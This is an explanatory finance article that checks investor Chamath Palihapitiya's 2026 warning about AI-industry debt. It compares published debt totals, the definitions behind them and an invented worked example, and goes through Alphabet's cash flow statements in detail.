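# Chamath Palihapitiya's warning about AI debt and how to check it

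## The warning and the financial terms needed to check it

AI debt is money that companies borrow to pay for AI chips, the data centers that house them and the power that runs them. In August 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that bond investors and private lenders were funding a growing share of the AI buildout. Fifteen months later Rijo (2026), in *AI's debt bill*, described Meta bonds that run to 2065, a 100-year note from Alphabet, sales of new shares, and deals that keep the borrowing off the companies' balance sheets.

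In November 2026 the investor Chamath Palihapitiya warned that the big AI companies are burning through their accumulated cash. He put the debt of the "AI complex", a term with no agreed list of companies, at roughly $340 billion to $400 billion, and said it could climb significantly through 2027. The day, occasion and full wording of his statement are unconfirmed, and the companies and obligations included in the range are unspecified.

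### Who borrows and who lends

A hyperscaler is one of the very large cloud and internet companies, such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Hyperscalers have older businesses, in advertising, retail or software, whose earnings can pay for data centers or reassure the lenders who finance them. A neocloud mainly buys AI chips and rents them out, and has no older business to support its borrowing. CoreWeave is one of the biggest. Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *Elon Musk warns more than 200 AI cloud companies face 'guppy-level death'* that a neocloud borrows heavily to buy its chips and depends on demand for computing power to repay its lenders, so it suffers if borrowing costs rise or customers cut their spending. An AI lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, develops the most advanced AI models. Labs rent much of their computing power from hyperscalers and neoclouds, so their revenue helps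 pay the interest on the debt those companies took on to buy chips.

Lending divides mainly into bonds, which a company sells to investors on a public market, and private credit, which investment funds and insurers lend directly. Fortune reported Bloomberg Intelligence's view that the hyperscalers' corporate debt was probably safe because the companies' existing cash flows backed it. Private credit was more mixed, with risks that varied from deal to deal, and one estimate in the same article put its contribution to AI at around $50 billion a quarter. Private loans are also harder to add up because they usually leave fewer public records than bonds do.

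### One warning, three claims

The claim that the companies are burning accumulated cash describes a change over time. A reader can test it against the cash flow statements that listed companies publish every quarter. The amount a company owes does not show whether it is burning cash.

The range of $340 billion to $400 billion is the amount of debt on a particular date, and it is hard to check without a list of the companies and obligations it includes. CoreWeave shows how much the total can depend on what is counted. Osmonbekov takes from its quarterly filing a figure of $35.6 billion in outstanding debt at the end of June 2026. Four months later, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis put the figure at more than $50 billion in *The AI Selloff Is a Debt Story* (2026). CoreWeave did borrow another $4.2 billion in September, but most of the gap is probably because Diamandis counts lease obligations,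 the rent that CoreWeave has contracted to pay, along with its loans. Neither figure is wrong, but a total for the whole industry involves the same choice for many companies. Private credit makes the missing list matter more, because at $50 billion a quarter it would supply $200 billion in a year, which is at least half of any amount in Palihapitiya's range.

A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* put the US Treasury bond market at almost $32 trillion. Palihapitiya's range is a little over 1% of that, which suggests that any danger depends more on who owes the money and who lent it than on the total. The AI debt can still be risky because a neocloud's loan may be backed only by some chips and a contract, whereas a government backs Treasury bonds.

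The claim that debt could climb significantly through 2027 is the vaguest of the three. It gives no probability or amount, so almost any increase would confirm it. It is also the least surprising, because S&P Global expects six large companies to spend more than $1.3 trillion in 2027. To test it properly, a reader has to decide beforehand how large a rise would count as significant.

### How a profitable company comes to borrow

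Simple arithmetic connects the cash and the debt. Larch, an invented company that rents out computing power, starts with $60 million in the bank, no debt and no old equipment on its books, and it pays no dividends.

Larch's operating cash flow is the cash its business brings in after paying wages, electricity bills, interest and tax. Its capital expenditure is what it spends on long-lived assets, here chips and buildings. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure. When free cash flow is positive, Larch's cash reserves grow. When it is negative, Larch has to draw on its reserves, borrow, or sell new shares. Net debt is what Larch owes minus its cash and any securities it could easily sell; a negative figure means it has more cash than debt.

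| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Capital expenditure | 80 | 150 | 200 |
| Free cash flow | 20 | −40 | −80 |
| New borrowing | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cash at year end | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Debt at year end | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Net debt at year end | −80 | −40 | 40 |
| Profit | 84 | 64 | 34 |

Larch's operating cash flow rises every year, but the company wants to grow faster than its customers' payments allow. In year 2 it covers the shortfall from savings. In year 3 the shortfall is $80 million, and Larch has only $40 million in cash, half of which it needs to keep for bills. So it spends the other $20 million and borrows $60 million.

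Larch still reports a profit because accountants spread the price of a chip over its expected life, even though the company pays for it up front. The yearly charge is called depreciation. If Larch's equipment lasts five years, depreciation in year 3 is a fifth of the $430 million it has spent so far, or $86 million. Subtracting that from its operating cash flow of $120 million leaves a profit of $34 million. Depreciation grows as Larch buys more equipment. If it spends another $200 million in year 4 and its operating cash flow stays at $120 million, depreciation rises to $126 million and Larch reports a loss of $6 million.

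There is a trap in reading the cash line by itself. Had Larch borrowed $100 million in year 3 instead of $60 million, it would have ended the year with $60 million in the bank, more than the year before, and a casual reader might conclude that it was not burning cash at all. Its net debt would be $40 million either way. For the claim about accumulated cash, then, free cash flow and net debt are better guides than the size of the bank balance. (For companies that pay dividends or buy back their own shares, these payments also use up cash, and free cash flow does not include them.)

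Larch is not necessarily in trouble. If its equipment earns enough over five years to repay the loan with interest, borrowing was the right decision, and a company that refused to borrow would have lost the customers to someone else. Negative free cash flow means that a company is spending more cash than it currently brings in. It doesn't show whether the income will follow, which is roughly the question Palihapitiya's argument started from. Even a hyperscaler can be in Larch's position. Meta, according to Osmonbekov, reported free cash flow of minus $2.1 billion in October 2026.

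### Palihapitiya and his interests

Fortune (2023) describes Palihapitiya as a former Facebook executive and the head of the investment firm Social Capital. He hosts All-In, a podcast on business, technology and society, with Jason Calacanis, David Sacks and David Friedberg. His nickname, the "SPAC king", comes from special-purpose acquisition companies, shell companies that raise money on the stock market and then look for a private business to merge with. He has warned about easy money before. Hetzner (2023), in *SPAC king Chamath Palihapitiya warns faux profits no longer cut it*, reported him telling loss-making startups that they faced a reckoning now that interest rates had risen above zero.

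Palihapitiya is not skeptical of the technology. Axios (2026) calls him an AI investor and reports his view that AI will change what people do at work without making them irrelevant. *Chamath Says AGI Is Here* (Alex, 2026) recounts an October interview on the Moonshots podcast in which he said that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work, may already exist. In the same interview, he was cautious about stocks and preferred to bet on electricity and cash flow.

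That preference is also a business position. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya warns neoclouds are undercapitalized as stranded compute risk grows* (2026) reproduces an October 25 post on X in which Palihapitiya wrote that he has "a portfolio of energized land assets", meaning sites with a power connection that a data center could use. Neoclouds and hyperscalers are his potential tenants, which gives him a view of the buildout that most commentators lack. He also has a financial interest in the idea that power, rather than chips, is scarce. But a collapse in lending would hurt him by leaving fewer potential tenants, so his warnings about weak borrowers do not simply serve his interest in the land.

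He is also a customer of the labs. In 2024 he founded the software company 8090, which later raised $135 million from Salesforce to build a platform on which AI agents work together on business software. According to Neuronfeed's report on his CNBC interview, 8090's spending on AI is heading above $10 million a year, a sum he found "very scary" for a small company. He suspected that the heads of larger companies had little idea how much their staff were spending on tokens, the units of text by which AI developers bill, and that some company would one day miss its earnings forecast by a few pennies a share as a result. He has a conflict of interest, since idle data centers and falling prices would be good for 8090, but the anecdote is more useful as evidence about repayment. The AI industry has to repay its loans from bills like 8090's, and he wanted to pay less even though he was enthusiastic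 about AI.

### From payback to debt: his argument in 2026

In February, Palihapitiya said at the World Governments Summit in Dubai that AI investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars could bring no return. *AI hype could cost billions with no return, warns top investor* (Al Qaydi, 2026) reports the speech but wrongly calls him chairman of Alibaba. He was then warning about spending in general and did not single out borrowing.

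The warning had become more specific by August 26, when he shared a chart of Anthropic's revenue in which Fable, the company's most capable model, accounted for only 11%. In his post, which appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya flags a payback problem for frontier AI labs* (2026), he concluded that a long "J curve" was building. The term describes an investment whose returns fall at first, while the money is being spent, and rise only later. If customers are content with cheaper models, returns on the most expensive ones will take longer to rise, or perhaps never will.

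The chart is weak evidence for so large a worry. One model's share of revenue at one moment is a poor guide to how much that model will earn over its life, and a lab may also use what it learns from building its best model in the cheaper ones that customers do buy. Later figures also counted against the warning. Anthropic's third-quarter results, discussed on All-In in October, showed revenue of $16.8 billion and free cash flow that had turned positive. One lab's good quarter doesn't establish that the whole industry will earn its money back, but Anthropic was the lab Palihapitiya had picked as his example.

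Webindia123's *AI infrastructure financing boom raises risk of private credit bubble* (2026) reports that in a mid-October post he asked whether private credit, which was paying for a growing part of the AI buildout, had become a bubble. He drew on research by his firm, Social Capital, so the post also advertised its work. According to the post, direct loans to US borrowers grew about 25-fold, from $96 billion in 2010 to $2.4 trillion in 2025, and the part that went to software and technology companies grew about 45-fold, from $22 billion to more than $1 trillion. He gave the recent example of a $35 billion vehicle that buys chips and leases them to Anthropic, and cited a finding by the Bank for International Settlements that private lenders charged AI companies barely more than they charged other borrowers.

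That growth may simply reflect private lenders taking over business from banks, so it is not evidence of a bubble by itself. His better point was that AI could hurt these lenders in two ways. If AI succeeds, it may ruin some of the older software companies that owe them money. If AI pays off more slowly than its builders hope, the companies that borrowed to build data centers will have trouble repaying. A lender with both kinds of loan could plausibly lose on both, even if it had hoped that one would offset the other.

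On the All-In episode of October 17 he applied this to one borrower, CoreWeave. *AI泡沫破了吗？* ("Has the AI bubble burst?"), by 鲍 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives a detailed account. Palihapitiya said that CoreWeave had about $35 billion of debt and needed roughly as much again to serve contracts it had already signed. The prices in those contracts are fixed, so the margin shrinks when interest rates rise and borrowing costs more. His team estimated that CoreWeave was within about $5 billion of breaking even, above or below. He thought that if the yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 6%, every business that depends on earning more than it pays to borrow would come under severe strain, however well AI was doing.

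By this stage he was arguing mainly about interest rates and contract terms, and hardly at all about whether AI is useful. This focus also explains his advice to Anthropic on the same episode. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Palihapitiya said it should accept $1 trillion and at once raise at least $250 billion from shareholders, which it would not have to repay, to secure its computing power for the next three to five years.

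The others on the episode were calmer. According to 鲍, all four speakers, including Palihapitiya, broadly agreed that the recent fall in AI stocks was ordinary turbulence, not a bursting bubble. Sacks pointed out that CoreWeave says it recovers the cost of its equipment in two and a half years, while a typical contract runs for five. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz had just heard from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, that computing power would stay scarce beyond 2028.

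Eight days later, Palihapitiya sounded more pessimistic. His October 25 post about his land was a response to Elon Musk, who expected a lot of computing equipment to end up stranded in half-finished data centers. Palihapitiya called neoclouds "disorganized and poorly capitalized", though he said some were better than others, and complained that hyperscalers took three months over a non-disclosure agreement. The same day, possibly in the same post, he predicted a turbulent 2027 in which companies would have paid for a lot of computing power that sat unused, according to Diamandis. Musk warned in reply that lenders had almost entirely abandoned the neoclouds.

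Chips can be both scarce and idle if the bottleneck is power and buildings, so Palihapitiya could consistently forecast idle chips a week after agreeing that chips were scarce. A chip in a warehouse can't supply computing power to waiting customers or earn money to repay the loan that bought it, and interest on that loan is due from the start. A landowner with grid connections to offer has good reason to notice this problem and to stress it.

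At the end of October he added that a small share of customers drives most AI spending. Lange (2026), in *Chamath Says Just 1% of Companies Drive 90% of AI Spending*, takes this as a sign that the whole AI supply chain may be less stable than it looks. If the 1% figure is right, a change of plans at a fairly small number of companies could affect a great many lenders.

Most of what Palihapitiya said about debt before November concerned neoclouds and private lenders. His November warning is broader. It describes companies burning through accumulated cash, which fits the hyperscalers much better than CoreWeave, which had $5.5 billion in cash and $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June. But this doesn't show that his $340 billion to $400 billion figure counts hyperscaler debt, or that it excludes the neoclouds and private loans he worried about in October.

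## Deciding what counts as AI debt

Published totals for AI debt in the autumn of 2026 range from about $105 billion to just over $4 trillion. The compilers mostly agree on the facts but count different borrowers and different obligations. Palihapitiya didn't list which borrowers or obligations he included in his figure of $340 billion to $400 billion. To check it, a reader has to work through the choices behind any such total, see how much each one changes the result, and look for a combination that produces his range.

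### Which borrowers

Most counts include the hyperscalers and Oracle, a database company that now builds data centers for AI labs. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI's partners are carrying $96 billion in debt*, reports a Bank of America estimate that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had taken on $121 billion of new debt that year to pay for AI.

Counting only the labs' own debt would miss most of the borrowing done on their behalf. Edwards also reports a Financial Times analysis that put the debt of OpenAI's suppliers at $96 billion. OpenAI had promised to buy $1.4 trillion of energy and computing power while expecting revenue of about $20 billion for the year, and its suppliers were borrowing to build what it had ordered. But only $58 billion of the total had been borrowed. SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave accounted for $30 billion of that, and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and the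 developer Crusoe for $28 billion. Oracle and the developer Vantage were still discussing the remaining $38 billion with their banks.

Neoclouds belong on almost any list of AI borrowers, but data center developers are easier to overlook. Zitron (2026), in *The Hater's Guide To AI Debt (Part 1)*, a newsletter hostile to the AI industry, describes how some neoclouds rent space from developers such as Core Scientific and Applied Digital. The developers borrow to put up the building and secure the power, and the neocloud borrows separately to fill it with chips, so counting only neocloud debt would miss the developers' debt.

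The list can grow much longer. Tianfeng Securities, a Chinese broker, found that companies across the global AI supply chain had $3.21 trillion of bonds outstanding on October 8, 2026, according to 金融界's *五大云厂商2026年至今发债2288亿美元，此前2018至2024年各年均未超过500亿美元* (2026), a machine-written summary of the broker's research. That is eight times the top of Palihapitiya's range. Many of those companies would have borrowed anyway, so the figure is a poor guide to how much debt AI has added. It does show how many lenders have some connection to the industry. A short list of companies that depend on AI income is more useful for judging who might default.

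### All of a company's debt, or only the part spent on AI

For a neocloud, the choice hardly matters because AI chips are its business. Amazon's debt is harder to classify because the company also has to pay for warehouses and delivery vans. Wallstreetcn, using Bloomberg data, ranked Amazon fourth among the world's bond issuers in 2026, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy. When Amazon sells a bond to build data centers, it has more cash left for warehouses, and vice versa, so a bond's stated purpose is only limited evidence of whether it should count as AI debt.

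The simplest method is to count all of a company's debt, which anyone can find on its balance sheet. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tracks seven companies this way: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, quotes Fed Governor Michael Barr as expecting their combined debt to pass $800 billion before the end of the year. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that it had passed that mark by the middle of the year. The total includes old debts unrelated to AI, such as the money Broadcom borrowed to buy the software company VMware.

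Counting only debt used for AI is closer to what most people mean by AI debt, but it requires judgment. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a range of $228 billion to $296 billion, a difference of $68 billion, for the bonds that the five big cloud companies, including Oracle, sold in 2026 to pay for data centers and hardware.

A cruder method is to count any borrowing above the usual level as AI debt. Bank of America found that those five companies had borrowed an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five years. If that is their ordinary borrowing, the other $93 billion of the 2025 total counts as AI debt. This assumes that nothing else changed, which is never quite true, but two people using the method will get the same answer.

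The Fed also estimates that all borrowers together had more than $1.1 trillion of public debt tied to advanced computing outstanding by October. That is about $300 billion more than the entire debt of the seven companies. Even if all of the seven companies' debt had funded AI, other borrowers would still owe that difference, and they probably owe a good deal more.

### Gross or net, outstanding or issued

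Gross debt is the full amount a company has to repay. Net debt subtracts the company's cash, so it gives a better idea of whether the company could repay. CoreWeave had $35.6 billion of gross debt at the end of June and about $30 billion of net debt. The difference can be much larger for a hyperscaler with a large cash reserve.

Net debt works for one company at a time but can mislead when added across an industry. Suppose one company has $90 billion in cash and $50 billion of debt, and another has $5 billion in cash and $35 billion of debt. Their net debts are minus $40 billion and $30 billion, which add up to minus $10 billion. That total hides the second company's debt, which the first company has no duty to repay. Gross debt is safer for an industry total, and the published counts generally use it.

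The choice between debt outstanding and debt issued causes more confusion than any other. Debt outstanding is what borrowers owe on a given day. Issuance is what they borrowed during a period, usually the year so far. A simple equation connects them:

debt at the end = debt at the start + new borrowing − repayments

Issuance leaves out debt that companies took on in earlier years and still owe. It can also count the same funding need twice. A developer may take a $100 million loan in February to start construction, then sell a $100 million bond in September to repay the loan. It has issued $200 million of debt but owes only $100 million. Over long periods the difference becomes very large. Tianfeng's supply-chain companies had issued $10.06 trillion of bonds over the years, but only $3.21 trillion was still outstanding.

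Journalists and banks still prefer to count issuance because every new bond has a date and a price, which makes a running total easy to keep. Issuance is the right measure of how much new debt investors are being asked to buy. But Palihapitiya was talking about the debt the AI complex carries, which ordinarily means the amount outstanding.

### Loans and bonds only, or leases as well

The case for counting leases as debt is that a company renting a data center for 15 years owes the rent almost as firmly as it would owe a loan. According to Edwards, CoreWeave's accounts for the third quarter of 2025 showed $14 billion of debt and another $39.1 billion in future lease agreements, so including the leases nearly quadruples the total.

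Accounting rules put a lease on the balance sheet only once it begins, so a debt total can include or leave out leases that a company has signed but not started. In October 2026, Diamandis put CoreWeave's loans and leases at more than $50 billion, and the loans alone came to about $40 billion. That leaves something over $10 billion for leases, far less than the leases CoreWeave had signed but not started a year earlier, so he was probably counting only leases that had begun.

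The Fed found that its seven companies had more than $1 trillion of signed leases that had not started and more than $2 trillion in other promises. These promises were mainly take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays whether or not it uses the service, and guarantees on the value of equipment. Lichtenberg notes the Fed's caution that these amounts are "not directly comparable" with debt. One reason is that they have not been discounted. Rent of $11 million a year for 15 years adds up to $165 million, but at 7% interest a lender would pay only about $100 million today to receive it. A guarantee is even less like ordinary debt, because the company pays only if the equipment is worth less than the guaranteed amount.

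Leases are also where most double counting begins. Take Larch, the invented company that owes $60 million for its chips, and suppose it moves into a new building on those terms:

- Alder, a developer, borrows $100 million to put up the building and offers Larch's 15-year lease as security.
- The lender is a private credit fund, which has itself borrowed $40 million of the money from a bank.
- A hyperscaler signs a take-or-pay contract to buy $90 million of computing power from Larch.

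Larch's loan paid for the chips and Alder's paid for the building, so both belong in the total, which is $160 million. Adding Larch's lease raises the total to $325 million but counts the building twice, because the rent repays Alder's loan. Adding the fund's bank loan raises it to $365 million, and adding the hyperscaler's contract raises it to $455 million, although nothing more has been built.

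The lease matters to anyone worried about Larch, and the fund's loan matters to anyone worried about the bank, but the entries can't be added together. The Fed found that the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, developers, private credit vehicles and utilities. That figure can't be added to the borrowers' totals either, because much of it is the lenders' side of debts already counted there.

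Omitting private credit, by contrast, makes most totals too small. The Fed's count of new debt covers public deals and Rule 144A securities, which companies sell to large institutions without registering them with the US securities regulator. According to EconoTimes, the count excludes Section 4(a)(2) placements, which a borrower negotiates privately with chosen lenders.

### One country or the world

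A national total suits a regulator responsible for that country's banks, but a world total is better for studying the AI industry because its borrowers and lenders are spread over many countries. In Tianfeng's data, US companies issued 48% of the AI supply chain's bonds in 2024 and 70% in 2026 up to early October, and they accounted for 91% of the increase. Choosing a US total over a world total therefore changes the size of the total somewhat but has very little effect on the measured increase.

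The five cloud companies' $228.8 billion was 29% of the bonds in the same data, which implies about $790 billion for the whole supply chain and about $550 billion for its US members. Borrowing in 2026 would therefore exceed Palihapitiya's range even if only US companies were counted.

### The published totals

The table gives the main totals in order of date. Several reached the public secondhand, and a few changed their meaning on the way.

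| Date | Compiler, and where reported | Amount | Scope | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Financial Times, in Edwards | $96 billion | OpenAI's suppliers | Borrowed, plus $38 billion in talks |
| November 2025 | Bank of America, in Edwards | $121 billion | Five cloud companies | Issued in 2025 |
| Early 2026 | Bloomberg, via Futurism | At least $200 billion | AI companies, without undisclosed private deals | Unclear, probably issued in 2025 |
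| October 2026 | Tianfeng, in 金融界 | $228.8 billion | Five cloud companies | Issued in 2026 |
| October 2026 | Tianfeng, in 金融界 | $3.21 trillion | Global AI supply chain | Outstanding, all purposes |
| October 2026 | S&P Global Ratings | $105.3 billion | 32 rated data center deals in North America | Issued |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg, in Wallstreetcn | Nearly $368 billion | Hyperscalers and data center developers | Bonds issued in 2026 |
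| November 2026 | Palihapitiya | $340–400 billion | "AI complex", unspecified | Presented as outstanding |
| November 2026 | Attributed to Pimco's chief executive, unconfirmed | More than $550 billion | AI-linked debt | Issued in 2026 |
| November 2026 | Federal Reserve, in Lichtenberg | More than $680 billion | Advanced computing | Issued by October |
| November 2026 | Federal Reserve, in Lichtenberg | More than $1.1 trillion | Advanced computing, public debt only | Outstanding |
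| November 2026 | Unnamed data provider | $599 billion | AI-related debt worldwide | Issued in 2026 |
| November 2026 | Bank of England, in EconoTimes | Just over $4 trillion | Hyperscalers | Debt plus other commitments |

Tangermann reports Bloomberg's $200 billion figure in *Tech Companies Showing Signs of Distress as They Run Out of Money*, an undated Futurism article that mentions events from around the start of February 2026. The figure seems to describe one year's borrowing, because it is close to the unnamed provider's figure of $226 billion for all AI-related debt issued in 2025. However, Tangermann writes that AI companies had "accrued" the debt, which sounds like an amount outstanding.

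That provider's figure of $599 billion for 2026 appears in 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026), which took it from another Chinese site. The figure is unusually broad, covering investment-grade bonds (those of borrowers with strong credit ratings), riskier high-yield bonds, loans and private debt. But the compiler isn't named, so nobody can look up how the figure was put together. Its size is at least plausible, since Austin Globe's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling* reported in June that the bank expected more than $570 billion for the year.

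Emmanuel Roman is the chief executive of Pimco, one of the world's largest bond investors. 钛媒体's *PIMCO首席执行官：与AI相关的融资规模未来五年可能增至约10万亿美元，达到过度水平* (2026) reports what he told a conference in Hong Kong on November 3. It gives his forecast for the next five years but no total for 2026, so the source of the $550 billion is unconfirmed. The amount is believable. Borrowers issued $80 billion of the $599 billion in November, so the running total was $519 billion when the month began and passed $550 billion during it.

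Sources disagree about what the $368 billion covers. EconoTimes describes it as investment-grade borrowing, while Wallstreetcn's account of Bloomberg's data includes high-yield bonds. Two days before Bloomberg's report, Yicai, a Chinese business news site, put AI-related financing in the high-grade bond market at a little over $300 billion worldwide. That fits Wallstreetcn's version better, since high-yield bonds would make up the difference.

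S&P's total of $105.3 billion is small because it covers only deals that the agency rates, so it is not an estimate of AI debt as a whole. EconoTimes' *S&P Global Ratings Dashboard Tracks $105.3 Billion in Data Center Debt Issuance* (2026) reports that 58.3% of the total, or about $61 billion, is project finance, meaning loans that a particular data center is supposed to repay out of its own income.

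### What could add up to $340 billion to $400 billion

Suppose first that Palihapitiya was counting the same kinds of debt that the $599 billion includes. Borrowers had issued another $226 billion in 2025, so even ignoring earlier debt, they would owe $825 billion by late November 2026 if they had repaid nothing. They would have had to repay $425 billion to owe only $400 billion, or $485 billion to owe only $340 billion. Either amount is more than half of what they had borrowed in two years. Repayment on this scale is not believable, because hyperscalers' bonds commonly run for years or decades, although bonds do replace some construction loans within months. Starting from $550 billion instead of $599 billion lowers the required repayments by only $49 billion.

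So either he used a narrower definition or his range is not an amount outstanding. The Fed's $1.1 trillion is about three times his range, and S&P's total is far below it. Four other definitions give totals close to it.

Bloomberg's $368 billion is the only published total in the table that falls inside the range, almost exactly in the middle. But it covers only ten months of bond sales. If this was his source, he, or whoever passed on his words, presented that borrowing as total debt. The figure would also have gone out of date quickly. Borrowers, mostly investment-grade, issued $80 billion of AI debt in November, so the same count had probably passed $400 billion by the end of the month.

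A second possibility is the debt that the five big cloud companies have taken on since the start of 2025. Adding Bank of America's figure of $121 billion for 2025 to figures of $228 billion to $296 billion for 2026 gives a total of $349 billion to $417 billion, which covers most of his range. Little of this debt is likely to have fallen due, so the total should also be close to the amount still outstanding. This reading fits his remark that these companies' accumulated cash was disappearing. However, it leaves out the neoclouds and private lenders that worried him in October, and it combines figures from different compilers, who may have counted debt differently.

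Private credit is the third match. Fortune reported in August 2025 that private lenders were supplying $50 billion a quarter. At that rate, they would have supplied $350 billion between the start of 2025 and September 2026, and $400 billion by the end of 2026. Those totals match his October posts very closely, but they apply one old estimate to two years in which other AI borrowing more than doubled.

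Net debt is the last candidate. If the Fed's seven companies owe about $800 billion and hold between $400 billion and $460 billion in cash and easily sold securities, their combined net debt falls inside his range. Anyone can check this against the seven balance sheets. This reading would connect the debt figure to his remark about cash, though few people would describe net debt as the debt a company carries.

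Of these, the new debt of the five cloud companies is the most likely definition, because it is an amount owed and it concerns the right companies. But the evidence for it is weak. Four very different definitions all give figures in or near the same $60 billion-wide range, so a match with the range proves very little, and none of them reproduces both ends of it.

The comparison does show that Palihapitiya's figure is low. If the total is what matters, he arguably understated his case by a factor of about three. But it is also reasonable to think that a total three times as large is not three times as dangerous, because a wider count includes more bonds from companies such as Microsoft, whose older businesses can pay them back.

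The low starting point also affects any test of his prediction that the debt could climb significantly through 2027. Comparing his $340 billion to $400 billion with the Fed's $1.1 trillion later would make the debt appear to roughly triple, even with no new borrowing. The Fed's measure is a better baseline because its scope is known and the Fed can repeat it.

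## Checking whether the largest companies are using up their cash

Palihapitiya's claim about cash is easier to check than his debt total, because it doesn't depend on which borrowers to count. The companies' quarterly accounts only partly match his description. Alphabet's business brought in less cash than the company spent on equipment and buildings in both the spring and the summer of 2026. Yet Alphabet ended the spring with more cash than it started with, because investors had put in considerably more than the shortfall.

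### The lines to look for

Free cash flow is calculated from two lines in the cash flow statement, net cash from operating activities and purchases of property and equipment (capital expenditure). The statement is in a company's earnings release and its longer quarterly filing (Form 10-Q). The balance sheet lists cash, easily sold securities and debt. Each figure is best compared with the same quarter a year earlier, because advertising and shopping peak before Christmas and large tax payments fall unevenly through the year.

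Some filings give cash flows only for the year so far, so the reader has to subtract the earlier quarters to get the latest one. Alphabet's operating cash flow was $84.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and $45.8 billion in the first quarter, which leaves $39.1 billion for the second. Financial years also differ: Microsoft's ends in June and Oracle's in May, so the Oracle quarter closest to the September quarter ends in August.

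Companies also define free cash flow differently. Meta subtracts repayments on some of its leases as well as capital expenditure, while Amazon first reduces its capital expenditure by incentives and the proceeds of property sales. These differences rarely change the sign of the result, but they can move it by a billion dollars or more. The long-term debt line can also mislead, because it leaves out debt due within a year.

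SpaceX needs more careful checking than the others because it went public only in 2026 and its accounts combine rockets and satellite internet with an AI business. A shortfall for the whole company could come from any of these businesses, so it makes sense to start with the results SpaceX reports for each one.

### Alphabet, line by line

A company can spend more than its income and still finish with more cash, as Alphabet did in its second quarter. The table rearranges the cash flow statement that Alphabet (2026) published in July.

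| April to June 2026 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Cash at the start | 38,063 |
| Operating cash flow | 39,069 |
| Capital expenditure | −44,924 |
| Stakes in private companies, minus sales | −20,326 |
| Easily sold securities bought, minus sales | −16,744 |
| Payments related to staff share awards | −6,573 |
| Dividends | −2,689 |
| New shares sold | 49,562 |
| New borrowing, minus repayments | 21,071 |
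| Everything else | −598 |
| Cash at the end | 55,911 |

Free cash flow, the second line plus the third, was minus $5.9 billion, down from $5.3 billion a year earlier. But investors put in $70.6 billion by buying shares and lending, and Alphabet's cash rose by $17.8 billion. If it had sold $17.8 billion less in shares, its cash balance would have been unchanged over the quarter, even though free cash flow was negative and debt rose by about $21 billion.

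The free cash flow figure also leaves out the $20.3 billion Alphabet spent on stakes in private companies, because those purchases don't count as capital expenditure. That amount is more than three times the shortfall.

Net debt should reflect all this, but Alphabet's figure needs a correction. Between the end of December and the end of June, long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion to $98.2 billion, while cash and easily sold securities rose from $126.8 billion to $242.5 billion. Net debt therefore went from minus $80 billion to minus $144 billion, an apparent improvement of $64 billion over six months of very heavy spending.

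Most of that improvement didn't come from Alphabet's business. Its easily sold securities grew by $90.4 billion, but it bought only $9.8 billion more of them than it sold. The other $80.6 billion is probably mostly its stake in SpaceX, which was counted among these securities once SpaceX's shares began trading. 凤凰网's *Alphabet财报* (2026), a Chinese account of the following quarter's results, attributes most of Alphabet's $99 billion gain on shareholdings in the spring to SpaceX and Anthropic, which was still private. Alphabet could presumably sell SpaceX shares to pay for data centers, though perhaps not quickly or at the full price, and their value can fall. Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026) reports that Alphabet's shareholdings lost $8.7 billion in the third quarter, a loss the analyst Luke Lango attributed to SpaceX.

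Without that $80.6 billion and the $49.6 billion from new shares, Alphabet's cash and securities would have exceeded its debt by only about $14 billion at the end of June, down from $80 billion six months before. This drop is the best support in Alphabet's accounts for Palihapitiya's warning. But data centers weren't the main reason for it, since operating cash flow exceeded capital expenditure by $4.3 billion over the half-year. Alphabet also spent $33.7 billion on acquisitions and intangible assets such as patents, and about $20 billion on stakes in private companies.

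### Why a negative quarter is not the same as running out

By the summer, Alphabet's operations no longer generated enough cash to pay for its data centers. In the third quarter, its operating cash flow was $42.3 billion and its capital expenditure was $51.4 billion, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). That left free cash flow at minus $9.1 billion, compared with $24.5 billion a year earlier.

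Spending had more than doubled, but that is only part of the explanation. Alphabet's operating cash flow also fell 13%, even though its operating income rose 30%. The main reason is working capital, the money a business has tied up in unsold inventory and bills its customers haven't paid. Working capital and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion of cash in the quarter, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier. Part of this was inventory, which grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September. The company doesn't explain the increase, but it has begun selling complete systems built around its own AI chips, so much of the inventory may be hardware it hasn't sold yet.

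If those items had come to zero, free cash flow would have been positive, at about $8.4 billion. Some of the shortfall may reverse, because money tied up in inventory returns when the inventory sells, but the capital expenditure won't. Alphabet plans to spend between $195 billion and $205 billion in 2026, which leaves $63 billion to $73 billion for the fourth quarter. That is more than operations would have brought in during the third quarter even without the drain from working capital, so another quarter of negative free cash flow looks likely.

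The result also depends on the period. Over the twelve months to September, Alphabet's free cash flow was still $19.7 billion, 73% less than a year before. In October 2026 it was therefore accurate to call its free cash flow either negative or positive, so a careful reader would check which period a claim covers.

A company runs out of money when it can't pay a bill that is due. Alphabet was far from that point. Its $55.9 billion in cash at the end of June would cover six quarters as bad as the third, even if it sold no securities and borrowed nothing more.

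### One phrase for very different companies

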